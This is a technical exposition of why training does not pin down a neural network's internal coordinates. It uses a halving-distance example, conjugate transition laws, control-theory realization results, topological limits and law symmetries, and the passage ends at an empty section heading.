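# Non-identifiability in learned representations: why training does not select the simplest coordinates

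## What it means for training to determine a representation

A neural network turns each input into a list of internal numbers before it produces an output. The function from inputs to these numbers is the network's representation. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are accurate, but it usually does not directly constrain the internal numbers. Two networks can therefore predict equally well while representing the same input with different numbers.

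Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, and non-identifiable otherwise. The distinction matters to anyone studying what a network has learned. For example, a physicist trying to recover a law of motion from a network's internal representation needs to know which of its features were determined by the data and which arose by chance in that training run.

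### A dot that halves its distance

Suppose a camera films a dot moving towards a wall. The dot's distance from the wall, z, halves at each step, so a dot that starts 8 centimetres away is next 4 centimetres away, then 2, then 1. z is the latent state, the hidden quantity that generates the frames. A network must predict the next frame from the pixels of the current one, without being given z.

The model has three parts. An encoder turns the frame into an internal number h, a transition law maps h to its value one step later, and a decoder turns that new value into a predicted frame. The training loss is the average squared difference between the pixels of the predicted frame and those of the real one. Training adjusts the weights of all three parts to reduce this loss.

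One perfect solution has an encoder that measures the distance itself, so that h = z, and a transition law that halves h. Another has h = log₂ z. Its internal numbers run 3, 2, 1, 0, the transition law subtracts 1, and the decoder draws the dot at distance 2 to the power h. A third has h = z³, which runs 512, 64, 8, 1, and its transition law divides by 8. All three models draw the same frames and have the same loss. Any change of coordinates, meaning any invertible map from one description of the state to another, leaves the predictions unchanged as long as the transition law and the decoder change to match.

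Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) built a real version of this set-up in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*. They trained a network with a plain squared-error loss to take two consecutive video frames, pass them through a narrow layer and predict the next two. It needed two frames because a single frame of a pendulum shows its angle but not its speed. They then estimated from the narrow layer how many variables the system has, and trained another network to compress that layer's output to exactly that many.

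Chen and colleagues stress that a system's state variables are not unique. A pendulum, for example, can be described by its angle and angular velocity or, they suggest, by its kinetic and potential energy. (The energies are a slightly loose example, since they omit which side of the vertical the arm is on and which way it is swinging.) According to Columbia Engineering's press release on the work (2022), the program found the same number of variables each time the researchers restarted it, but the variables themselves differed. For a double pendulum, two of the four variables loosely tracked the angles of the arms. The researchers could not match the other two to any physical quantity they tried, although the program's predictions were good.

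### The definition

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, state the idea formally. Fix the distribution of the data, the family of models and the loss. Collect every setting of the weights that reaches the minimum of the expected loss, where "expected" means averaged over the whole distribution and not over a finite sample. Each such setting gives a representation function f. Now choose a class H of maps from the space of internal numbers to itself. The representation is identifiable up to H if, for every pair of minimisers with representations f and f′, some map h in H satisfies

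f = h ∘ f′,

that is, applying h to the second model's numbers gives the first model's numbers. Nelson and colleagues also allow a tolerance ε and require only ‖f − h ∘ f′‖ ≤ ε, where the left side is the largest discrepancy over all inputs, apart from inputs of probability zero.

The definition requires a map in H to connect every pair of minimisers, so a single pair that no such map connects refutes the claim, but agreement between two training runs does not prove it. The definition also sets aside finite data and imperfect optimisation, and it does not describe which minimiser a given optimiser will reach. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) note in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that identifiability is an asymptotic property that no finite dataset achieves.

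For the halving dot, z and log₂ z both belong to minimisers, and no linear map turns one into the other, so with flexible enough networks the representation is not identifiable up to linear maps. It is identifiable up to invertible maps, because different distances lead to different next frames and every perfect encoder must therefore assign them different numbers. Any two encoders that do this are related by an invertible map. A claim of identifiability up to a class of maps H is more informative when H is smaller.

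The definition comes from an older one in statistics, under which a model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different probability distributions. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard relaxation, which allows two parameter settings to give the same distribution only if they are equivalent in some stated sense.

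Economists developed a separate notion of identifiability, which concerns whether the data determine the structure that produced them. Nelson and colleagues distinguish this structural identifiability, where retraining gives the correct representation up to H, from statistical identifiability, where retraining gives the same representation up to H. If every run on the halving dot produced log₂ z, the representation would be consistent across runs, but no linear map would recover the distance from it.

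Judging whether a representation is correct requires a standard from outside the loss. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that talk of recovering the true latent variables assumes that such variables objectively exist and that the model family contains the real data-generating process. Sometimes the images offer a reason to prefer one variable. Nelson and colleagues consider a white square sliding across a black frame. A small shift of a given size changes the same area of the picture wherever the square is, so distance along the family of images is proportional to the change in position, but not to the change in its logarithm. A loss that scores only the predicted frames does not reward a representation for having this proportionality.

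### A ladder of classes

What training determines depends on H, so the table compares the usual choices. Each row shows a class of maps that training might leave undetermined, with one example from the class. The examples use a state of two numbers, a dot's distance z₁ from the left wall and its distance z₂ from the floor, with true values (4, 2).

| Left undetermined | Example | (4, 2) becomes | What every minimiser shares |
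|---|---|---|---|
| Any diffeomorphism | (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) | (4, 18) | Which states differ, and which are neighbours |
| Any invertible affine map | (2z₁ + z₂ + 3, z₂ − 1) | (13, 1) | Straight lines and midpoints |
| Rotation or reflection | ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2) | (1.41, 4.24) | All distances and angles |
| Reordering, with a separate rescaling of each coordinate | (3z₂, −z₁/2) | (6, −2) | One coordinate for each original quantity |
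| Nothing | (z₁, z₂) | (4, 2) | Everything |

A diffeomorphism is a change of coordinates that is smooth in both directions, so it can bend and stretch the state space but not tear or fold it. According to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), the representation is determined only up to a diffeomorphism in general deep latent variable models, where a neural decoder produces the data from continuous hidden variables. Even this weak guarantee assumes smoothness, which training does not necessarily produce. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) plots the variables that networks learned from videos of a mass on a spring, pendulums and a fluid wake. With no constraint on the representation, the trajectories repeatedly broke off in large jumps. Adding smoothness constraints made the trajectories much more coherent.

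A representation has linear identifiability when training determines it up to an invertible linear map. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, reports the argument that this guarantee is useful in practice because a linear layer placed after the representation can undo the ambiguity. The survey also notes that affine maps, which are linear maps plus a shift, generally preserve neither angles nor distances. So if only linear identifiability holds, finding that a network places two inputs close together reveals little about the task, since an equally good network may place them far apart.

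Factor analysis is a classical model that explains data as a linear mixture of hidden Gaussian variables plus noise. It determines those variables only up to rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances. Xi and Bloem-Reddy trace this ambiguity to the assumed distribution. A round Gaussian cloud looks the same after a rotation, so the rotation can't be detected, but a stretch would change the cloud and could be.

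A more recent example is *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional experimental data* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026), which learned a two-number state from video of a pendulum. The state closely matched a polar plot of the pendulum's motion, up to a rotation and a reflection. The researchers had chosen that plot themselves as a suitable way to draw a periodic angle. It is already a nonlinear change of coordinates from angle and angular velocity, so the match does not mean that a rotation alone would recover those two quantities. The match also involves only one learned state, whereas identifiability is a claim about all minimisers.

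Linear independent component analysis, which assumes that the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian, recovers them up to reordering and separate rescaling. Each learned number then corresponds to one original quantity, in unknown units and in an unknown order. The classes in the ladder are not strictly nested at this point, because tripling one coordinate is not a rotation and most rotations mix the coordinates. The two classes overlap in the signed permutations, which only reorder coordinates and flip signs. Nelson and colleagues regard this small remaining ambiguity as generally unresolvable, because the data do not determine, for example, whether a horizontal position should increase from the left or from the right.

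Exact recovery leaves no freedom in the representation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a model strongly identifiable when each observation has only one possible latent code. This definition establishes only that the code is unique. Calling it the true state also requires the structural assumption that the real process belongs to the model family.

The ladder also gives a way to measure how closely two networks' representations match. Nelson and colleagues took pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data, fitted the best map from each class between their representations, and recorded the average remaining error as a fraction of the size of the representation space. For two small language models from the Pythia family, the error was 0.219 after the best permutation, 0.150 after the best rigid map with an overall scaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. Larger classes tend to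 fit better because they have more freedom, so the relevant quantity is the drop in error at each step. For this pair, most of the drop came from allowing rotations.

### Bending each coordinate separately

One common class of maps does not fit on the ladder. These maps can reorder the coordinates and apply a separate invertible function, possibly nonlinear, to each one, as in (log z₁, z₂³). Each learned number still depends on a single original quantity. This class is neither weaker nor stronger than the linear maps, because (log z₁, z₂³) is not linear, and the linear map (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) mixes the two distances, which no map in this class can do.

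Researchers who want representations with one factor per coordinate usually aim for this class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) calls the underlying factors disentangled when they are determined up to element-wise maps and permutations. *Identifying latent state transitions in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2025) proves that the hidden states behind sequences such as video can be determined to this extent, under conditions on how the system's noise varies.

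The better guarantee depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if every model that fits the data equally well gives the same result. Suppose the task is to take two frames, with the dot 4 and 8 centimetres from the left wall, average their internal numbers and decode the result. If training leaves only an affine map undetermined, every model draws the dot at 6 centimetres. A model that stores log z₁ draws it at about 5.7. If the task is to find an internal number that depends only on the distance from the wall, the logarithm works but an arbitrary linear mixture fails.

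### Three failures of uniqueness

The term "non-identifiable" covers several largely unrelated situations, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

**Different weights can compute the same representation.** Swapping two hidden units in an encoder, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. So does doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving the weights out of it. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, by Yao, Muller and Locatello, gives a simple example using a differential equation. If a quantity x changes at the rate abx, observations of x can determine the product ab but not a and b separately. Replacing the product with a single growth rate c removes the ambiguity. This kind of ambiguity makes weights harder to compare but doesn't affect the study of the representation itself.

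**Different representations can give the same predictions.** This is the case discussed here, and z and log₂ z are an example. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses it in a network with two linear layers, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The hidden representation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels.

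Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves, using a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose a solution whose hidden representations of the items trace the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved the task with the lowest possible error. The similarities between its hidden representations were highly structured, but the structure had nothing to do with the hierarchy, so anyone who tried to infer the task from those similarities would have reached the wrong answer.

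**Models can agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.** If the training frames show the dot only between 1 and 8 centimetres from the wall, the loss does not constrain the prediction for a dot at 20 centimetres. In the linear network, if some direction in the input space never occurs in the data, the weights that act on it can take any value without changing the training loss. Two networks with equal losses may then give different outputs on an input that has a component in that direction. Because their predictions differ, new observations could in principle distinguish these networks, whereas no further frames of the halving dot could distinguish z from log₂ z.

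Papers do not always keep these distinctions. Kivva and colleagues, for instance, treat "underspecification" as another name for non-identifiability, and they warn that without identifiability a small change in the data or the training settings may produce a wildly different model. That warning could refer to any of the three. The formal definition is narrower because it compares representation functions, ignoring differences in weights that leave the function unchanged, and compares them only on inputs that the data distribution can produce.

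### The open question

A perfect model of the halving dot can also use less natural coordinates. For example, the encoder could compute h = z + ½ sin z. This is an invertible function of the distance z, so a matching transition law and decoder exist, and the predicted frames are as good as before, but the transition law no longer has a simple formula. A physicist would describe the dot using z, with the rule "halve", or perhaps log₂ z, with the rule "subtract one", rather than h. The training loss is the same for all three, so any preference for the simplest would have to come from something else.

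## Changes of coordinates that leave every prediction unchanged

A change of coordinates need not affect a model's predictions. The proof takes a few lines and applies to any model that encodes an observation, advances the result by a transition law and decodes it, not just to a model of the halving dot.

### The proof

Let E be the encoder, F the transition law and D the decoder. From an observation x, the model predicts D(F(E(x))). Now choose any invertible map h on the internal numbers and build a second model from these parts:

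- encoder: Ẽ = h ∘ E
- transition law: F̃ = h ∘ F ∘ h⁻¹
- decoder: D̃ = D ∘ h⁻¹

The new encoder applies the old one and then recodes the result. The new law undoes the recoding, applies the old law and recodes again. The new decoder undoes the recoding before it draws the frame. The second model's prediction is

D̃(F̃(Ẽ(x)))
= D(h⁻¹(h(F(h⁻¹(h(E(x))))))), by the definitions
= D(h⁻¹(h(F(E(x))))), because the inner h⁻¹ cancels h
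= D(F(E(x))), because the outer h⁻¹ cancels h.

Predictions further ahead also agree. Applying F̃ twice gives h ∘ F ∘ h⁻¹ ∘ h ∘ F ∘ h⁻¹. The h⁻¹ ∘ h in the middle cancels, leaving h ∘ F ∘ F ∘ h⁻¹. The same happens for any number of steps.

The argument holds even if the first model is inaccurate. If the first model draws the dot a millimetre too far left, so does the second, and any loss that depends only on the predicted frames has the same value for both. The argument also does not require h to be smooth, or even continuous.

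Mathematicians call F and F̃ conjugate laws. For some special choices of h, the two laws are identical, so the recoding cannot be detected even from the law.

For the halving dot, take h(z) = z + z³ and start the dot 1 centimetre from the wall.

| Distance z | Stored number z + z³ | Ratio to the previous stored number | Distance after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
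| 0.25 | 0.265625 | 0.425 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.126953 | 0.478 | 0.125 |

The distance falls by a constant factor of 0.5, but the stored number falls by a different factor at each step. To find the new law, write w for the stored number. One step later its value is z/2 + z³/8, and since z³ = w − z, this equals

F̃(w) = (w + 3h⁻¹(w))/8.

For w = 2 the distance is 1, and the formula gives (2 + 3)/8 = 0.625, as in the table. Writing F̃ without h⁻¹ means solving the cubic equation z + z³ = w, whose solution is

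z = ∛(w/2 + √(w²/4 + 1/27)) + ∛(w/2 − √(w²/4 + 1/27)).

So "halve" has become a formula with square roots inside cube roots, while the decoded distances agree exactly.

### Models without a decoder

Some models never predict pixels. A joint-embedding predictive architecture encodes both the current observation and a later one, and trains its transition law to predict the representation of the later observation. Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, proves the corresponding result for these models. Let X_C be the current observation (the context), X_T the later one (the target), and ε any side information, such as the elapsed time or an action. Suppose the law predicts perfectly, so that E(X_T) = F(E(X_C), ε) except in cases of probability zero. For any invertible h, define Ẽ = h ∘ E and F̃(w, ε) = h(F(h⁻¹(w), ε)). Then

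F̃(Ẽ(X_C), ε) = h(F(E(X_C), ε)) = h(E(X_T)) = Ẽ(X_T),

and the recoded law predicts the recoded target perfectly. The side information stays as it was, because an action or a time interval has its own meaning outside the model.

Unlike the version with a decoder, this version assumes perfect prediction. Without a decoder, h changes both the prediction and the target, and it can change the distance between them when they differ. Huang adds that one of the two laws can need a much more complicated formula than the other, and uses this to motivate a penalty on complicated laws.

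### Systems that change continuously

For a system that obeys a differential equation, the new law follows from the chain rule. Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, derive it as follows. The state obeys dz/dt = f(z), and the model stores w instead, where z = g(w) and g is a diffeomorphism (g is the h⁻¹ of the proof above). Differentiating z = g(w) gives dz/dt = ∇g(w) dw/dt, where ∇g(w) is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. The left side equals f(g(w)), so

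dw/dt = [∇g(w)]⁻¹ f(g(w)).

Here g must be smooth in both directions, since otherwise the matrix might not exist or might have no inverse.

If a dot's distance z halves in each unit of time, then dz/dt = −(ln 2)z. If the model stores w = z + z³ instead, the equation becomes dw/dt = −(ln 2)(3w − 2z), where z is again given by the cubic formula. If it stores u = log₂ z, the equation is du/dt = −1.

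Every smooth recoding of the true variables obeys a differential equation of its own. Trenta and colleagues conclude that fitting a differential equation to learned variables does not, by itself, restrict how those variables relate to the true ones. Finding an equation that fits a network's internal numbers well is therefore not enough to show that those numbers are the physical variables.

### The converse in control theory

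Equally good models can also differ in ways that the proof's construction doesn't cover, if one of them stores something superfluous. Suppose a reflection flashes at random places in the input frames, and the loss depends only on the predicted position of the dot. One encoder might store the place of the latest flash and another might not. Both models predict the dot equally well, but no invertible map connects their representations, because the flash's place can't be recovered from the one that discarded it.

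If two models predict every future frame exactly and their internal numbers carry no superfluous information, an invertible map always connects one model's numbers to the other's, for the same reason as with the halving dot. Without superfluous information, each model gives observations the same number whenever they have the same future. Observations with different futures need different numbers, so two observations share a number in one model exactly when they share one in the other. Pairing the two models' numbers for each observation therefore gives an invertible map h, with E′ = h ∘ E, although h may be highly discontinuous.

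Control engineers obtained stronger results decades earlier, when they asked how far a machine's inputs and outputs determine its internal state. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied systems of the form

dx/dt = Fx + Gu, y = Hx,

where u is the list of inputs, y the list of outputs and x the state. The data are the impulse response: the outputs that follow a very short, sharp pulse at each input when the system starts at rest. Many choices of the matrices F, G and H reproduce the same response. Kalman called a choice irreducible if its state has the fewest possible components. This is the case exactly when the system is controllable, so that the inputs can drive the state anywhere, and observable, so that the outputs reveal all of it.

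For systems whose response does not change over time, Kalman's theorem is that all irreducible models with constant matrices differ only by one constant invertible matrix T. If one has state x and matrices F, G and H, another has

state Tx, with matrices TFT⁻¹, TG and HT⁻¹.

The proof makes these replacements with h = T. G puts information into the state, as an encoder does, and H reads it out, as a decoder does. By the theorem, only the choice of T remains free. The changes of coordinates are all linear because Kalman compared only linear models. Replacing a state variable with its cube would generally make the model nonlinear.

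*Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* (Sussmann, 1976) extended the result to nonlinear systems. The functions that describe the motion and the output must be real analytic (a power series describes them near every point), and the motion must be complete (it never runs off to infinity in a finite time). The minimal model, again one that is controllable and observable, is then unique up to an isomorphism. *Observability (deterministic systems) and realization theory* (Gauthier, 2009), a survey of the field, states this as uniqueness up to a diffeomorphism of the state spaces.

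Both theorems assume that an experimenter can choose the inputs. Gauthier's definition of controllability requires that the motions produced by different inputs, and by alternating between them, cover every direction in the state space. A film of an undisturbed pendulum does not meet this condition, because the state has two dimensions and the film shows only one direction of motion from each state. The pairing argument still gives an invertible map between two perfect models of the pendulum, but guaranteeing that the map is smooth requires another assumption.

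### What no smooth change of coordinates can alter

A recoding can make a law's formula unrecognisable, but it preserves several of the law's properties. A fixed point is a state that the law leaves unchanged. If F(z) = z, then F̃(h(z)) = h(F(z)) = h(z), so h maps each fixed point of the old law to a fixed point of the new one, and the two laws have the same number of fixed points. The same argument applied to repeated steps shows that a cycle of five states remains a cycle of five states.

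Near a fixed point, the law's Jacobian J (its matrix of partial derivatives) describes how small disturbances grow or shrink. By the chain rule, the Jacobian in the new coordinates is AJA⁻¹, where A is the Jacobian of h at the fixed point. J and AJA⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, which are the factors by which disturbances grow or shrink along each matrix's eigenvectors. The fixed point therefore keeps its type, so disturbances that die away in one smooth coordinate system die away in all of them. The table for z + z³ gives a one-dimensional example. As the dot nears the wall, the ratios 0.3125, 0.425 and 0.478 approach 0.5, the eigenvalue of the halving law at its fixed point z = 0.

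The rule does not apply at zero to two recodings from the previous section, because neither is a diffeomorphism there. Storing z³ gives the law "divide by 8", whose eigenvalue at zero is 1/8 instead of 1/2. Although z³ is smooth and invertible, its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. Storing log₂ z gives the law "subtract 1", which has no fixed point. The logarithm is defined only for positive distances, where the halving law has no fixed point either.

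These invariants can have physical meaning. For example, a frictionless pendulum whose angle obeys θ″ = −sin θ in suitable units has two equilibria. When it hangs straight down, the eigenvalues are ±i, so small swings repeat every 2π units of time. When it balances upright, the eigenvalues are ±1, so almost any disturbance grows. Every exact model in smooth coordinates has the same two equilibria with the same eigenvalues. A researcher can therefore check whether a learned law has these properties without knowing which coordinates the network uses.

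Trenta and colleagues give a two-variable example that shows what can change. In the original variables,

dz₁/dt = −z₂ + z₁³ + z₁z₂², dz₂/dt = z₁ + z₁²z₂ + z₂³.

Substituting z₁ = w₁ + w₂ and z₂ = w₁ − w₂ gives

dw₁/dt = w₂ + 2w₁³ + 2w₁w₂², dw₂/dt = −w₁ + 2w₁²w₂ + 2w₂³.

The cubic coefficients double, each new variable mixes both old ones, and trajectories circle the origin in the opposite direction. The eigenvalues at the origin are ±i in both versions.

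Whether a law is linear can also depend on the coordinates. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Autoencoding Dynamics*, note that some continuous change of coordinates makes the law exactly linear throughout the region where every trajectory converges to a given stable equilibrium. The change need not be smooth at the equilibrium, so it may alter the eigenvalues, as z³ does.

The change of coordinates h preserves periods measured in seconds only because it does not alter time. Kalman considered allowing changes of coordinates that also stretch time, but excluded them because Newtonian physics does not permit that.

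### Why a circle does not fit on a line

A change of coordinates also preserves the topology of the state space, including how many pieces it has and whether it contains loops or holes. This limits what an encoder with few internal numbers can do.

If the states form a circle, like the positions of a clock hand, a continuous encoder that gives each angle θ a single number φ(θ) must give the same number to some pair of opposite positions. The difference between opposite positions is d(θ) = φ(θ) − φ(θ + π). Increasing θ by π swaps the two positions, so d keeps its size but changes sign. Since d is continuous, it must be zero at some angle, where the two opposite positions share a number. The decoder then returns the same point for both. On a circle of radius 1 the two positions are 2 apart, so the decoder is wrong by at least 1 for at least one of them.

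More data or a larger network does not help. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics* (2022) demonstrates this in its supplementary material by applying six standard dimension-reduction methods to 20 evenly spaced points on a circle. The methods reduce each point to a single number, and points from different parts of the circle end up mixed together.

The average error can still be tiny. An encoder can lay most of the circle along a line and use the short remaining arc to return from one end to the other. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that when the number of internal numbers equals the dimension of the state space, the average error can be arbitrarily small, even though the worst error cannot. With fewer internal numbers than dimensions, the worst error has a positive lower bound in every region, however small.

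They then trained a network to encode and decode motion on a circle using a single number. The motion followed dθ/dt = sin 2θ, which has four equilibria, at the east, north, west and south points. The learned code was one-to-one except within about 0.014 radians of the east point, where the encoder had placed the cut. The learned law approximately preserved the equilibrium at the west point but had none at the east point, where it pushed the state in one direction. The missing equilibrium showed that the encoder was not a change of coordinates, although the decoded motion was almost perfect away from the east point.

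The same failure occurs with video. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics* also reports a test with the software that Chen and colleagues released for their work on hidden state variables. The video showed a chemical reaction-diffusion system that had settled into a repeating cycle, so its states formed a closed loop. A model with two internal numbers gave trajectories almost indistinguishable from the real ones, while a model with one number gave trajectories with sharp jumps. Dividing the loop into three overlapping arcs, each with its own one-number code, removed the jumps.

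Adding an extra internal number is the simpler remedy. A smooth n-dimensional state space always fits into 2n dimensions without cuts or overlaps, and often into fewer. The pendulum's states form a cylinder, with the angle running round it and the angular velocity along it. The cylinder fits into two dimensions as a flat ring, where the direction from the centre gives the angle and the distance gives the angular velocity.

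Another construction still encodes each position on the circle as one number, but the code is not unique. The encoder cuts the circle, the number continues past 2π under the law without resetting, and the decoder maps 0, 2π and 4π to the same position. Kvalheim and Sontag show that such a model can follow the motion for all time from every starting point outside an arbitrarily small arc. The model is not minimal, because each position has infinitely many codes. In Gauthier's terms it is weakly minimal, because nearby codes give different predictions but codes a full turn apart give the same ones.

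### Recoding every layer separately

In a feed-forward network, the cancellation in the proof works independently for the representation at each hidden layer. Let fᵢ be the function that maps layer i to layer i + 1. We can recode each hidden layer with its own invertible map gᵢ if we also replace fᵢ by gᵢ₊₁ ∘ fᵢ ∘ gᵢ⁻¹. The inverse in the next function cancels each gᵢ, so the network's output does not change. An interpretation that does not depend on arbitrary coordinates can therefore use only features that all such recodings leave unchanged.

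Few properties of a layer stay the same under every change of coordinates. Near a given input, a smooth layer's response to small changes is approximately linear and given by its Jacobian J. Changing coordinates before and after the layer turns J into BJA⁻¹, where A and B are the Jacobians of the two changes. A and B can be any invertible matrices, so J can become any matrix of the same shape and rank. The rank is the number of independent directions that the layer passes on. If a layer of 512 numbers depends on the previous layer only through a summary of 22 numbers, its Jacobian has rank at most 22 in every coordinate system.

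Changes of coordinates also preserve the topology of each set of inputs that share an output. If a layer has only six possible inputs and maps four of them to one output and two to another, no relabelling can turn it into a layer that maps three to each. When the inputs are continuous, a change of coordinates can stretch or shrink a set of inputs that share an output, but a set that forms a loop remains a loop.

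Whether a layer is sparse depends on the choice of coordinates. A layer is sparse if each of its outputs depends on only a few of its inputs, and researchers often look for sparsity as a sign of meaningful structure. In a layer whose matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), each output depends on both inputs, but recoding the outputs by the matrix's inverse gives the identity matrix, in which each output depends on only one input. Because a suitable recoding can make any linear layer sparse, finding coordinates in which a layer is sparse is not informative unless something independent restricts the choice of coordinates.

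A transition law allows fewer changes of coordinates, because the state it produces is also its next input. The same change of coordinates h must therefore apply to both its input and its output. At a fixed point this means A = B, so J becomes AJA⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as J as well as the same rank.

The halving dot shows why the recoding must be the same at every time step. Suppose the model stored the distance multiplied by 2ᵗ at step t. The distances 8, 4, 2 and 1 would become 8, 8, 8 and 8, and the law would be "do nothing". With 4ᵗ they would become 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the law would be "double". The predictions would still be correct if the decoder divided by the right factor at each step. Kalman found the same effect in linear systems that vary over time, where a stable model and an unstable one can have the same impulse response. Input and output data may therefore not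 determine whether the system is stable. A time-dependent change of coordinates T(t) preserves stability if the matrix and its inverse stay within fixed bounds. A model that reuses one encoder, one law and one decoder at every step excludes these time-dependent recodings.

| Property | One smooth recoding of a state that feeds back into itself | A separate smooth recoding at each layer |
|---|---|---|
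| Rank of the Jacobian | Preserved | Preserved |
| Topology of the inputs that share an output | Preserved | Preserved |
| Number of fixed points, and periods | Preserved | Not preserved |
| Eigenvalues at fixed points | Preserved | Not preserved |
| Sparsity | Not preserved | Not preserved |

### Networks of finite size

The proof allows any invertible h, but a network of fixed size can compute only some functions. A network of rectified linear units, for example, computes only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot compute z + z³ exactly. Such limits rule out most of the recoded models, and the remaining ambiguity may be small. Kalman's theorem is an extreme case, where restricting every part of the model to be linear leaves only a matrix undetermined.

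Restricting one part of the model is often not enough. Suppose the law can only multiply by a constant, but the encoder and decoder are flexible. At positive distances, the model can still store z, z³ or any other positive power zᵏ, because halving z divides zᵏ by 2ᵏ, which is also multiplication by a constant.

Larger networks can also approximate the excluded recodings. Kvalheim and Sontag show that if the available functions can approximate every continuous function, then some choice of encoder, law and decoder reproduces the motion to any desired accuracy over any fixed period, outside the small region near a cut. Their argument requires only that small changes to these three parts cause small changes in the predictions, so it applies equally when the parts are recoded by any continuous h with a continuous inverse. The resulting networks have slightly different losses, and training might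 favour one over another for that reason. But these differences depend on which functions the architecture approximates well, and those need not be the ones that give the simplest law.

Researchers also have practical reasons to avoid tight restrictions. Trenta and colleagues first limited part of their model to polynomials, to match the assumptions of their theorem. The polynomials were not flexible enough during training and gave unsatisfactory results, so the team switched to ordinary neural networks.

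### Losses measured on the internal numbers

Changing coordinates does not affect a loss on predicted frames, but it can change a loss on predicted representations. Suppose a model stores the dot's distance z and has an imperfect law that multiplies it by 0.6. From a distance of 1, it predicts 0.6 when the true value is 0.5, a squared error of 0.01. If the model stores 0.1z instead, the same mistake gives a squared error of 0.0001. If it stores z + z³, the prediction is 0.816, the target is 0.625, and the squared error is about 0.036. After decoding, all three models place the dot at 0.6.

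A model can lower a loss on its internal numbers by shrinking them. In the limit, the encoder gives every observation the same number, and a law that leaves that number unchanged predicts it perfectly. Unlike a change of coordinates, this collapse destroys the information about the state. Huang therefore requires a convention that fixes the scale, such as giving each internal number unit variance.

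Such a convention removes the reward for shrinking but leaves most of the freedom to choose coordinates. Any h with finite variance, including z + z³, can meet it after a shift and a rescaling, and a model that predicts perfectly has zero loss in every such coordinate system. For an imperfect model, the loss can differ between them. The coordinate z + z³ gives more weight than z to errors at large distances and less to errors near the wall, so which has the lower loss depends on where the law's errors occur.

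## Why a simple law leaves more freedom than a complicated one

Most changes of coordinates alter the transition law, so knowing the law rules them out. Suppose researchers build the rule "halve" into a model of the halving dot and train only the encoder and decoder. The model can no longer store the cube of the distance, z³, because it falls to an eighth at each step, but it can still store 3z, which also halves.

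A symmetry of a law F is an invertible map h for which

h ∘ F = F ∘ h.

A recoding h is a symmetry of the law F if recoding the state and then advancing it gives the same result as advancing it and then recoding, so that F ∘ h = h ∘ F. This is equivalent to h ∘ F ∘ h⁻¹ = F, which means that recoding by h leaves the law unchanged. The set of all symmetries of a law is called its centralizer.

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, proved that if a model has the exact law F, the numbers it stores can differ from the true states only by a symmetry of F. They assume that the law is deterministic, that different states produce different frames, that the data cover every state, and that the decoder exactly inverts the encoder. Let h be the map from the true state to the number the model stores for that state's frame. When the true state is z, the model stores h(z) and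 predicts that the next stored number will be F(h(z)). The next true state is F(z), which the encoder stores as h(F(z)). The prediction is correct for every frame only if F(h(z)) = h(F(z)) for every z, which makes h a symmetry of F. Conversely, recoding a perfect model by any symmetry of F gives another perfect model with the same law.

Researchers can rule out the most recodings when they know the exact law. If they know only that the law belongs to some family, they also cannot detect a recoding that turns one member of the family into another. Ahuja and colleagues point out that such recodings are easy to construct when the family is as flexible as a general neural network.

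### Standing still and drifting

The simplest law F is the identity, under which nothing changes. It commutes with every invertible h, since h ∘ F and F ∘ h both equal h. An ordinary autoencoder is the same case because it only has to reconstruct its input, and Ahuja and colleagues conclude that its encoder is essentially unconstrained.

Now let a dot move along an endless rail at 1 centimetre per step, so that the law is x → x + 1. This law commutes with h(x) = x + 0.1 sin(2πx), because

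h(x + 1) = x + 1 + 0.1 sin(2πx + 2π) = h(x) + 1.

The slope of h never falls below 1 − 0.2π, or about 0.37, so h is invertible. A model that uses h stores the positions 0.25, 1.25 and 2.25 as 0.35, 1.35 and 2.35, and the positions 0.75 and 1.75 as 0.65 and 1.65. Both sequences advance by 1 at each step, as the law requires, but the stored values for 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.3 apart instead of 0.5.

If a function p repeats every centimetre, x + p(x) is another symmetry as long as the sum increases with x. The law only connects positions a whole number of centimetres apart, so a model can space the positions within one centimetre in any way, provided it repeats that spacing in all the others.

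Filming at a second frame rate can remove this freedom. If some films have a frame interval √2 times as long, their law is x → x + √2, and p must repeat every √2 centimetres as well as every centimetre. It must therefore repeat over every distance m + n√2, where m and n are integers, and these distances can be arbitrarily small. A continuous function that repeats over arbitrarily small distances is constant, so only the shifts x + c remain. Doubling the frame rate would help less, because p could still be any function that repeats every half centimetre. Ahuja and colleagues prove the general rule that when several known laws act on the same state, the only freedom left is the symmetries they all share.

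### Turning a circle

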